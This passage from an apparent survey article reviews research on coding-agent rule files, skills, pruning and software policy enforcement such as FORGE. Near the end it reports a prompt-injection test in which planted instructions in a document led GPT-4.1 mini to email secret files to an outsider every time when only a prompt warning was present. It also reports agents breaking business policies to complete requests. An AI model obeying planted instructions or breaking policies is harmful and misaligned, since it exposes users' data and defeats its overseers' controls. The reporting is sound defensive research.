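For a coding agent, the equivalent is to get the fix working and then apply the rules on style, commit messages and changelogs. The agent needs rules that affect the solution itself, such as a ban on new dependencies, from the start, or it may have to redo the work.

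### Formats and the newest models

The newest models in the accuracy tests above are from the first half of 2026. Two papers from July 2026 include newer models but measure other effects. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models open questions such as "Name a tree", then asked the same questions again but required a structured format. Answers became slightly more predictable on average, but only six of the 44 models changed significantly. These questions have many right answers, so the change isn't a loss of accuracy, but it does show that a required format can affect the content of an answer.

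*PhantomFill* (2026) found a more serious problem, in which models invent information because a format requires them to fill in a field. GPT-5.5 did this, while Claude Haiku and Opus mostly avoided it by breaking the format and answering in prose. The only set-up that never invented a value or broke the format combined a frontier model with a format that let it mark the answer as unavailable. Here the harm came from a single requirement that the model couldn't honestly meet, and adding an option fixed it.

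## What rule files do to coding agents in real repositories

Few tests so far have used rule files that developers wrote for their own projects. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich, is the best-known one that did. It gave coding agents real development tasks with and without a rule file and counted how many they solved. The paper was first released in February 2026 and later revised, so its current figures differ from early press accounts. The Decoder reported that developers' files raised success by about 4 percentage points, and InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* (2026) reported that rule files may often hinder agents. In the revised paper, developers' files raised success by 2.4 points, but neither these files nor the other kind tested made a significant difference.

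### Tasks with no file, a generated file and the developers' file

The usual benchmarks draw on famous projects that had no rule files at the time, so Gloaguen and colleagues searched GitHub for Python projects with a rule file, a test suite and at least 400 pull requests (proposed changes to the code). From 5,694 pull requests in 12 repositories, they built 138 tasks, a mix of bug fixes and new features. Many of the original changes came without tests, so a language model wrote the hidden tests and the task descriptions. The researchers loosened the tests for 25 tasks, for example where a test required one exact error message. The developers' rule files averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003.

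The team added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which is drawn from the same benchmark as SWE-bench Verified. Each agent tried every task once with no rule file and once with a file it had generated using the set-up command its maker recommends. Each agent also tried the 138 new tasks once with the developers' file.

| Tasks and rule file | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | Average |
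|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| SWE-bench Lite, generated file | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% | 48.3% |
| New tasks, no file | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% | 59.6% |
| New tasks, generated file | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% | 57.8% |
| New tasks, developers' file | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% | 62.0% |

Generated files lowered the success rate by about 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and 2 points on the new tasks (p = 0.37), while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). All three differences could easily be chance. The developers' files beat the generated ones (p = 0.038), though that is the smallest p-value of four tests. The gap between them is 4.2 percentage points; the paper's figure of 7% is relative.

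The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. These increases are all statistically significant but vary a lot between agents. With the developers' file, GPT-5.2's cost per task went from $0.38 to $0.54, a rise of 42%, while GPT-5.1 mini's went from $0.18 to $0.19.

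### What the agents did differently

Records of tool calls show that the agents acted on the rule files, so ignored instructions don't explain the lack of gain. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the rule file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a rule file, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost.

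Gloaguen and colleagues then removed one kind of content at a time from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2. Removing the testing instructions, which had led the model to do extra testing, cut its cost by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite. Its success rate didn't change significantly on either.

Eight of the 12 developer-written files contained an overview of the codebase, as did nearly all the generated ones except GPT-5.1 mini's. Agents with a rule file still took about as many steps as those without one to reach the first file that the real fix had changed, although an overview should help them find it. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps because it searched for the rule file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although its prompt already contained the text.

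The overviews probably repeated what the agents could read elsewhere in the repository. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average across the three agents they tested this way and outperformed the developers' files. A rule file may therefore be more useful in a poorly documented project than in the projects most benchmarks use.

The rule files also made agents reason more. GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens with a generated file on SWE-bench Lite, and 20% more with the developers' file on the new tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the added instructions make the task harder, since this model adjusts how much it reasons to how hard the task seems. GPT-5.2's step counts are consistent with this. It took under 2% more steps with the file on SWE-bench Lite, so it must have reasoned more per step. GPT-5.1 mini used 10% more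 reasoning tokens but also took about 11% more steps, so the extra steps are enough to explain its increase.

GPT-5.2's result gives some support to the view that every rule detracts from the task. The rules mostly increased token use, and any loss of accuracy was too small for the study to detect.

### Long files and short ones

Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between the length of a rule file and either success or cost, which is some evidence against the idea that harm grows with the amount of text. This agrees with the experiment in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, where success didn't decline between 0 and 50 rules. It is weaker evidence than the experiment, though, because the developers' files came from only 12 projects. Long and short files usually belonged to different codebases with different bugs, and nobody tested a shortened version of the same file.

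### The smallest loss such a study can detect

A result of "no significant difference" is only as informative as the study is precise. In a paired comparison, the uncertainty comes from the tasks whose result changed. If a share `d` of `n` tasks changes, and roughly as many improve as get worse, the 95% margin of error is about

`margin = 1.96 × √(d / n)`

If the rule file changes whether an agent passes or fails on a fifth of the 138 tasks, the margin of error for that agent is 1.96 × √(0.2 / 138), or about 7.5 percentage points. Suppose that of those roughly 28 tasks, 12 went from fail to pass and 16 from pass to fail. The agent's pass rate would fall by 2.9 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance in this study.

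The assumption that a fifth of tasks change outcome is close to what happened. In the experiment that removed parts of the generated files, the published success rates and p-values imply that between 16 and 24 of the 138 tasks changed outcome, which gives margins of 5.7 to 7 points. Averaging over four agents would reduce the margin to about 3.7 points if their results were independent, but they worked on the same tasks, so the true margin is probably somewhat higher. The changes of −2 and +2.4 points are within the margin either way. Getting a single agent's margin down to 3 points would take about 850 tasks.

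Success rates can vary between runs even when the rule file stays the same. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) ran one set-up with Claude Opus 4.7 three times on the same tasks and got success rates of 48.8%, 53.6% and 48.8%. Gloaguen and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the differences they measured include variation of this size as well as the effect of the files. Their study is good evidence that rule files don't cause large losses in task success, but the effect could still be a loss of two or three percentage points or a gain of five.

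### Two newer agents and the reasons they failed

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested newer models on far fewer tasks. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python projects with good rule files of 248 to 1,236 words. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions.

| Guidance | Claude Code | Codex |
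|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| Full rule file in the prompt | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Project notes to read when needed | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

Khatri puts the effect on success at under 10 percentage points for Claude Code and under 15 for Codex, but the true effects may be larger. On most tasks the agent always passed or always failed, whatever the guidance, so few tasks could show an effect. In Khatri's simulation, the experiment would have detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Going from three repeats to ten in the same simulation raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, although Khatri concludes that more tasks are needed and that more repeats would barely help.

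Khatri reports that agents rarely lacked a fact about the project in the near misses, where only one to four tests failed. One task in a Google Firebase library required the code to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In a compiler project, the agent had learned from the code which arguments to reject, but it connected the check incorrectly.

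To test whether the real rule files could have helped, Khatri reran two of these tasks, 36 times in total. Codex failed all 18 of its runs. Claude Code failed the compiler task every time, and on the Firebase task it passed two of three runs with no guidance, one of three with the rule file and none of three with the project notes. Three runs per condition are too few to show that guidance hurt, but there was no sign that it turned failures into passes. The baggage rules in *τ-bench* raised success because the agent had no other way to learn them, whereas a coding agent can usually read the code.

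### Why some agents run faster with a rule file

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the ETH Zurich result on cost. Codex recreated 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median run time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output fell 16.6%, from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. The researchers didn't test whether the code was correct, but they read 50 of the results to check that the agent hadn't simply done less.

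Both studies ran Codex, so their disagreement can't be mainly due to one using Codex and the other using Claude, which is the explanation Khatri suggests. Gloaguen and colleagues paired Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the GPT-5.2-Codex model that Lulla and colleagues used, and Codex's cost rose more than that of any other agent they tested.

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Output is a small share of the tokens an agent uses, because every call sends the whole prompt again. In the Lulla experiment, median input rose by 3.4% with the file and mean input fell by 9.7%, but neither change was significant. If an output token costs eight times as much as a new input token, and a cached input token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the average run would have been about 14% cheaper with the file, but a run with the median token counts only about 2%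 cheaper. Lulla and colleagues likewise infer that much of the saving in output came from a few very expensive runs.

Token counts can also be a poor guide to cost when a team changes agents. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) tested a tool that compresses an agent's context. The tool raised the cost per successful task by 46% on Claude Code but lowered it by about 12% on Codex. The study didn't test rule files, but its results show why a team should track what it spends per finished task.

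The studies also used different tasks and files. Lulla and colleagues included only changes of up to 100 lines and rule files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. Such a description can save the agent a search, whereas an instruction to test thoroughly adds work to every task.

The rule file for the compiler opshin, one of Khatri's projects, warns that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt was 23% shorter. These figures come from only five tasks, so they could be due to chance. On the Firebase library, whose tests are fast, Claude Code took 82 seconds longer with guidance than without.

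A rule file can raise or lower costs depending on its instructions. The 20% increase in the ETH Zurich study is an average over files with a lot of testing advice, so it probably doesn't apply to a file that contains a few hard-to-find commands.

### A weaker model with better guidance

The clearest gain in task success was measured in a small open model. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B four times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, enough runs to detect differences of a few percentage points.

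| Guidance | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| Project summary with general advice | 28.3% |
| The same guidance after refinement | 33.0% |

To refine the guidance, the model invented bugs in each project, tried to fix them, and revised the file wherever its attempts went wrong. The added lines were mostly specific, such as which file to trace for a given kind of bug. The refined files were 63% longer than the originals, at about 2,750 characters, and led to significantly better results. Length and content changed together, so this doesn't show that longer files are better, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any added rule hurts.

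The guidance helped the model produce more patches that the test software could evaluate, an increase of 14.5 percentage points over no guidance. It didn't make those patches any better. In every condition, about 59% of them were correct. Shepard and Albrecht also limited the model to 16,000 tokens of context, which made wasted searches especially harmful. An agent that nearly always submits a workable patch has much less to gain from guidance. Files tuned for Qwen also disrupted the work of another small model, from Nvidia.

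### The newest models and one badly worded rule

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested the most recent models in October 2026, on small web applications built for the experiment instead of real repositories. Four agents together passed 98.2% of the hidden tests without a rule file and 90.9% with a 278-word one. Almost all of the drop came from Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

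The file told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys, which the tasks didn't ask for. These keys prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice. Codex made them mandatory, so its code failed the hidden tests, which sent requests without keys. The other agents prioritized the task. Codex passed every test when given a neutral file of the same length, so the content of the rules caused the failures, not the amount of text.

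The size of the loss is weak evidence about ordinary projects. Each application had only 5 to 12 tests, so one misreading could fail most of them, and Dhuri ran each combination once. Codex's reading of the rule was also defensible. But the case shows that two conflicting rules can still make a current model perform much worse, even in a rule file shorter than most.

### Code quality after the tests pass

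These experiments all measure agents' test results or cost, but teams also write rules to keep code easy to maintain. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 509 open-source repositories that had adopted coding agents. Among those where an agent was the first AI tool, a standard measure of code complexity rose by 53% in repositories with no AI configuration files and by 27% in those with at least one. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 24% and 14%, respectively.

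This would be a large benefit if the files caused it, and pass rates wouldn't show it. But the teams chose whether to write the files. The repositories that had them were more popular and more active, and their developers may have reviewed code more strictly or used better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also recorded only whether a repository had such files, not how many rules they contained, so the comparison doesn't show whether a team with ten rules would benefit from adding forty more.

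## Keeping the rule set small: pruning, recorded reasons and loading on demand

Teams tend to add more rules to a file than they remove. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed individual rules through the edit histories of rule files in 1,867 public GitHub repositories. At its last version, the median file had 39 rules, and one file in ten had 131 or more. The number of rules in a file grew by an average of 226% over the file's life, but the median growth was only about 19%, so a minority of files that grew enormously account for much of the average. Still, among repositories whose files had more than one version, 64% ended with more rules than they started with and 27% with fewer.

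Developers rarely delete rules one at a time. About two thirds of the rules that disappeared went in a commit that removed at least three quarters of the file. Afterwards the files grew again, and slightly faster than before. Outside these rewrites, a rule becomes safer as it ages. Chakrabarti fitted this curve, in which `a` is the rule's age, counted in commits that changed the file:

`chance that the next commit deletes the rule = 0.072 × e^(−0.222a)`

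The chance that a rule is removed is 5.8% when it is one commit old and 0.8% when it is ten commits old. If this pattern holds, about three quarters of all rules survive until someone rewrites the file.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a rule and then don't dare to remove it. People delete their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people's, which is consistent with this explanation. Only 0.9% of rules state a reason, and files with at least one stated reason had a third fewer rewrites. Developers may also remove bad rules early, so that the old rules left are mostly useful. Chakrabarti rejects this alternative because a model of it fits the data badly. But with a second fitting method, that model did nearly as well as the forgetting model (an R² of 0.54 against 0.66), so both may contribute.

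The commit messages don't support Chakrabarti's further claim that prompts grow until agents stop working. Of 1,018 messages for rewrites, 5% described the file as too long, and none described it as having stopped working.

### Why testing the rules is hard

A team that has forgotten why a rule exists can still test whether the agent needs it. But to be sure of finding the smallest set that works, the team would have to test every combination. Each rule can be in or out, so `n` rules give 2^n combinations. Ten rules give 1,024, and 39 give about 550 billion.

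Removing one rule at a time takes only 39 comparisons, but it can mislead when two rules cover the same need. For example, a file might have two rules that each lead the agent to run tests, which it wouldn't do without at least one of them.

| Rules in the file | Does the agent run the tests? |
|---|---|
| Both | yes |
| Only "run the test suite before you commit" | yes |
| Only "never commit code that fails a test" | yes |
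| Neither | no |

Removing either rule changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. If the team then deletes both, the agent stops testing.

The 2^n figure is a worst case. The team could delete the first rule and then test the second against the shortened file. That test would show that the agent now needs the second rule. This method takes one comparison per rule and leaves a file in which every remaining rule matters, though perhaps not the smallest such file. Measurement error is harder to avoid. Ten deletions that each lower the score by half a point, too little to notice, lower it by five points together.

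### Recording why each rule exists

Chakrabarti proposes giving each rule a comment that records why someone added it. Whoever maintains the file reads the comments, and software removes them before the prompt reaches the working agent.

Chakrabarti tested the idea on 184 small writing tasks adapted from IFEval, each with two or three hidden requirements. In every round, one copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a response under the current rules. A second copy, the maintainer, received vague feedback such as "the response's word count is off" and could add or delete rules. The maintainer started afresh each round, so comments were its only record of earlier rounds. IFEval's original instructions show how many rules each task really needs, which gives a measure of surplus:

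`excess size = (rules in the prompt / rules in the original instructions) − 1`

The table shows the results after 51 rounds.

| What the maintainer could read | Rules | Excess size | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Rules with generic comments | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Rules with their recorded reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

Recording reasons removed nearly all the surplus rules but didn't help the maintainer find the right ones. The working model met 44% of the requirements, about half the 85.6% achieved with the original instructions. The surplus rules did no visible harm, since the model met the same share with three times as many rules, although even that larger set had only 6.6 rules, which is few for a real file.

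The form of the comments mattered a great deal. The successful comments recorded the failure that prompted the rule, a guess at the requirement behind it, the result that would prove the guess wrong, and guesses already ruled out. In a shorter test, free-form notes left an excess of 83.6%, almost the same as no comments (84.1%), while structured comments left none. A note like "added after the March outage" may therefore not be enough. Comments also mattered more for stronger maintainers. Without comments, Claude Opus 5 ended with 6.7 times as many rules as the original instructions had, compared with 1.7 times for Haiku.

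The test on real repositories was much smaller. Chakrabarti took 11 rule files that their owners had later cut drastically, and had a model reconstruct the reason for each rule from the project's history. Claude Sonnet 5 then pruned the original files, with or without seeing those reasons. Haiku attempted 37 tasks under each version, and two judge models checked its work against the rules the owners had kept.

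| Version of the file | Average number of rules | Compliance with the kept rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| Owners' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti reports a 17.7% relative gain for the last row over the owners' rewrites, or 6.7 percentage points. Pruning with reasons gained only 2.1 points over leaving the file alone, and the pruned file still had 92 rules, though nobody checked whether the code worked.

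Haiku followed the 27 scored rules more often with the original file of 111 rules than with a short file containing only those 27. We would expect the opposite if extra rules always lowered compliance. The comparison favours the original file, though, because Chakrabarti used only tasks on which Haiku had followed at least one rule with that file.

Chakrabarti warns that automatic pruning will sometimes delete a rule whose reason still holds, and advises teams to have a person approve deletions and to exempt safety rules from pruning.

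### How progressive disclosure works

A team can also keep a rule but load it only when a task calls for it. This is progressive disclosure, and coding agents mostly do it with skills, the instruction files for particular kinds of work that Anthropic used when it shortened Claude Code's system prompt. It works in four steps:

1. When a session starts, the agent loads only the name and a short description of each skill.
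2. The model reads the task and judges from the descriptions whether a skill applies.
3. If one does, the model requests it, and the agent adds the full text to the prompt.
4. The model follows the instructions, and opens any further files they refer to when it needs them.

Loading skills on demand shortens the prompt. In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it at the software company Workday on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which had to find a code hidden in the right skill. With 50 skills, loading on demand cut the largest model's token use from 14,875 to 2,719 and raised its success rate from 13% to 72%. But with 20 skills, another model's success rate fell from 68% to 38%. These models are far weaker than the ones in today's coding agents, and finding a code is much simpler than following a procedure.

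Loading on demand also has costs, because the agent needs a list of what it can load and often an extra call to load it. Nakasuji (2026), in *Skill Blocks*, sets these against the savings. In simplified form:

`tokens saved = Σ (1 − p_i) × s_i − overhead`

Here `s_i` is the length of section `i` and `p_i` is the chance that a task needs it. Suppose a file has ten procedures of 300 tokens, and each is needed in one task out of ten. Leaving out the unneeded ones saves 2,700 tokens on average. If loading the right one takes an extra call that resends a 5,000-token prompt, the agent uses more tokens than it saves. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, the extra call costs only as much as 500 uncached tokens. On a long job, the agent also avoids sending the unused text on every later call.

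Nakasuji's measurements with GPT-5.5 show the same trade-off. In a science simulation with 6,100 tokens of instructions, where a task usually needed one of 16 procedures, loading on demand cut input by 62.5%, counting each cached token as a tenth of a token. In a household game with 1,100 tokens of instructions, which the agent needed all the time, the reduction was 12.6%. On trivia questions, a prompt that pushed the model to load sections before answering raised input by 48.4%. Success rates didn't differ detectably, though these tests could have missed a modest loss.

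On spreadsheet tasks, deleting six sections cut input by 55.5% without making the agent perform worse, while loading them on demand cut it by at most 39.8%. Deleting a section makes sense if no task needs it. But Nakasuji chose the sections using results from these same tasks, so new tasks might need some of them.

### Focused and comprehensive skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether skills improve the work itself. It tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 specialised tasks, running each task three times with skills written by people and three times without. Skills raised average success from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where the models' training already covers much of what a skill could add.

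The benchmark is also a common source for the claim that short skills beat long ones.

| Length of the skills | Tasks | Success without skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 37.6% | +19.0 |
| Standard | 22 | 19.8% | +21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 39.3% | +14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 39.3% | +0.7 |

The last row is weak evidence because it covers only five tasks, so a single task can move its average by up to 20 points. *SoK* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the benchmark, in which comprehensive skills lowered success by 2.9 points. The rows also contain different tasks, and nobody shortened a comprehensive skill and ran the same task again. Tasks that need exhaustive documentation may just be harder to help with. The same caution applies to the number of skills, where tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four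 or more gained 10.1.

Success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, the skill prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, replaced an approach the model would have handled better, or relied on a tool the model couldn't debug. Even a short skill could cause any of these problems. Skills the models wrote for themselves lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, partly because they contained mistakes stated confidently and partly because the agents often never opened them.

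### When an always-loaded file wins

Agents can't benefit from a skill they don't open, and this determined the result of the best-known comparison between skills and rule files. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* tested agents on new features, absent from the models' training data, of Next.js, the web company's framework for building websites.

| Guidance | Tasks passed |
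|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A skill with the documentation | 53% |
| The skill, plus an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The agent never opened the skill in 56% of cases. It did so in over 95% of cases when AGENTS.md included an instruction to use the skill, but results depended on the wording. Agents told that they "MUST" invoke the skill read the documentation first and missed details of the project, while agents told to explore the project first did better.

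The winning file also used progressive disclosure. It held an 8-kilobyte list of documentation files, which the agent opened when it needed them, and an instruction to trust them over its training. The result therefore supports keeping a pointer to the documentation in context at all times, but is little evidence for loading all of it. The test was probably small. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but every pass rate it published matches a whole number out of 19. If there were 19 tasks, the gap between 79% and 100% was four tasks.

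Some, but not all, newer models open skills far more reliably. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks that each called for one particular skill. GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Opus opened that skill in 94% to 97% of runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 did so in about a third. Those three reached 65% to 71% in Codex. Performance fell mostly as the number of available skills rose from one to ten, and changed little between ten and 30. Much larger collections cause more errors. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy at choosing the right skill was 96% to 98% with 16 to 32 skills but only 64% with 256.

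After opening a skill in Claude Code, the models satisfied only 58% to 64% of its requirements. When Han and colleagues put a skill's full text in the prompt from the start, models used the skill more often but followed it no better. Agents that followed a skill badly completed fewer tasks than they did with no skill.

The more skills an agent needs, the less likely it is to open all of them, just as it is less likely to follow every rule when there are more rules. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a larger study, gives the example of an agent that opens each of four skills 60% of the time, independently, and so opens all four in only 13% of runs.

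An always-loaded file therefore suits short rules that apply to most tasks and facts that the agent wouldn't know to look for. It is also safer for a rule that matters every time. Skills suit long, rarely needed procedures with an obvious trigger. Vercel recommends them for jobs that users start explicitly, such as upgrading to a new version of Next.js. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts each session by loading every file that CLAUDE.md imports, so splitting a long CLAUDE.md into imported files doesn't by itself shorten the prompt.

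### A procedure for pruning

The following example uses invented numbers. A team has 39 rules and wants to know which it can delete.

1. The team sets aside its safety rules, then sorts the rest into six groups by topic. Rules that cover the same need go in the same group, which avoids the trap of the two testing rules.
2. It collects 200 tasks from its own finished work, each with tests, and makes sure that every group applies to a good number of them.
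3. Before running anything, it decides that a loss of 5 points would matter, either in task success or in compliance with the rules it removes.
4. It runs every task three times with the full file and three times without each group. It averages the three runs, so that each task counts once, and compares each task with itself.

Suppose the margin of error for task success is 3.5 points, calculated in much the same way as for the repository studies above. The results for four of the groups might look like this.

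| Group removed | Task success (95% interval) | Compliance with the removed rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code style | −1.0 (−4.5 to +2.5) | −1 | delete |
| Changelog and commits | 0.0 (−3.5 to +3.5) | −61 | keep |
| Testing | −2.5 (−6.0 to +1.0) | −2 | run more tasks |
| Build commands | −9.0 (−12.5 to −5.5) | −20 | keep |

The team can delete the style rules because the agent copies the style of the surrounding code anyway. The tests alone wouldn't show that the changelog rules are needed. The interval for the effect of deleting the testing rules includes losses of more than 5 points, so the team can't yet conclude that deleting them is safe. If a group of rules matters, the team can split it in half and test each half.

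Afterwards, the team deletes all the groups approved for removal at once and compares the shortened file with the original on new tasks. This catches small losses that add up, groups that looked harmless by chance, and pairs of groups that met the same need, where deleting either one did no harm but deleting both does.

The main experiment takes 4,200 runs, compared with 24,000 for removing each of the 39 rules separately. At the $0.38 to $0.54 per task that Codex with GPT-5.2 cost in the ETH Zurich study, the 4,200 runs would cost roughly $1,600 to $2,300. A team with only 20 suitable tasks can't detect a 5-point loss at any reasonable number of repeats. Such a team would do better to read the file, correct what is out of date, merge duplicates and move rare procedures into skills. Claude Code's `/doctor` command is designed to trim rule files and skills.

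If the team moves a group of rules into a skill, it should also count how often the agent opens that skill. Opening it in 60 runs out of 60 is good evidence of a rate above 95%, because an agent with a 95% rate would do that only about 5% of the time. Ten runs are too few, because the same agent would open the skill in all ten about 60% of the time.

For each group of rules it keeps, the team records the failure the rules prevent, the test result and the model used in the test. When the team changes models, it can rerun the tasks that the old model did worse on without those rules, and see whether the new model still needs them.

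## Setting policy outside the prompt: software checks and training

Even if a team prunes its rules or loads them on demand, they are still text that the model may not follow. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) argues that compliance matters more for a rule file than for a single prompt, because the file's policies apply to every task in a session. A team can also put a policy in the software around the model, or train the model to follow it. The choice depends mostly on whether a program can detect when an agent breaks the policy.

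### Policies that a program can check

| Policy | Can a program check it? | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Indent with two spaces | yes | formatter or linter |
| Don't break existing features | partly | tests |
| Never delete production data | mostly | permissions |
| Spend at most $50 on a task | yes | a check before each paid call |
| Don't refactor unrelated code | partly, by limiting which files may change | file permissions and review |
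| Explain the change clearly | no | prompt, training or a human reviewer |

A linter is a program that scans code for style violations and common mistakes. Linters and tests check code after the agent has written it, and the agent can then fix the problems they find. Permissions block an action before it happens. If an agent's database account lacks delete rights, the agent can't delete anything through that account, whatever its prompt contains.

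A check on tool calls is more flexible, and works like this:

1. The model requests a call, such as `git push`, which uploads its changes.
2. Before running the call, the agent software hands it to a checking program.
3. The program compares the call, and sometimes the record of earlier calls, with the policy.
4. It lets the call run, refuses it with a reason, or waits for a person to approve it.
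5. After a refusal, the model reads the reason and tries something else.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a tool of this kind called FORGE. In one of their examples, FORGE blocks a push until security scans have covered every recent edit. A list of forbidden commands couldn't express that rule, because whether a push is allowed depends on what the agent did before it.

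Other policies need judgement, and people often disagree about whether an agent has followed them. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators of customer-service conversations agreed on policy compliance only 65% to 74% of the time. No automatic evaluator, including several judge models, did better than calling every conversation compliant. The paper recommends turning each clause of a policy into a check on recorded events where possible, and separately listing the clauses open to interpretation.

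### The same policy in the prompt and in software

To find out what enforcement adds, a researcher has to give two groups of agents the same written policy and enforce it for only one. Shlomov and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 gained 37.7 points on back-office tasks in their test of IBM's agent, but their comparison agent had no policies at all, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from enforcement.

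Palumbo and colleagues ran the right comparison on the airline and shop tasks of *τ²-Bench* by giving every agent the policy document in its prompt and adding FORGE in half of the runs.

| Model | Airline, prompt only → with FORGE | Shop, prompt only → with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 88.4% → 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 82.9% → 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% → 81.0% | 87.5% → 87.3% |
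| Average | 74.7% → 81.5% | 86.3% → 87.4% |

Average cost rose by less than 4%. FORGE blocked something in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and success on those rose by 31.1 points, which accounts for the whole average gain on the airline tasks. The benchmark counts a forbidden change to the database as a failure, so an agent that FORGE stops in time can still succeed. The result shows that enforcement can prevent mistakes without lowering success, but it doesn't show that the agents reasoned better.

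The difference was larger when someone was trying to trick the agent. Palumbo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini summarise a document that contained planted instructions to email secret files to an outsider. The agent sent the files in all five runs when it had only a warning in its prompt. It never sent them with FORGE, under any of three policies, and it still completed a legitimate version of the task every time.

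Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) found a larger trade-off in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work at Redpanda Data, which has a commercial version of the system they tested. Their agents used simulated business software, and a run failed if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Adding enforcement on top of the prompt cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% instead of 79.1%. Still, the share of work that was both useful and safe rose by 21.8 points, so the agents without enforcement must have fulfilled many requests by breaking the policy.

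Software can also enforce a policy while the model is writing. Princis, Sharma and David (2026), in *TreeCoder*, did this with constrained decoding for short Python problems. When an unfinished program breaks a rule, their system abandons it and tries another continuation. The rules only repeated what the prompt already contained. The table gives results for CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023.

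| Enforced rule | Outputs that broke it when it was only in the prompt | Correct programs when enforced |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.3% |
| No comments | 4.1% | 32.8% |
| Valid syntax | 2.4% | 34.0% |
| Right function name and arguments | 1.9% | 36.1% |
| Runs without an error | 39.6% | 47.1% |
| Valid types and syntax | 25.9% | 47.5% |
| Passes the public tests | 55.6% | 60.0% |

Enforcing syntax, tests and the ban on comments together gave 60.7%, hardly more than enforcing the tests alone. Most of the gain therefore comes from letting the model try again when a program fails its tests, which a modern coding agent does anyway. The ban on comments neither helped nor hurt. Princis and colleagues applied the rules to a reasoning model only after it had finished thinking, which fits the earlier finding that models do better when they solve a problem before formatting the answer.

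All three studies kept the policy in the prompt, so they don't show whether a team can delete a rule from it once software enforces that rule.

### What a check can't express

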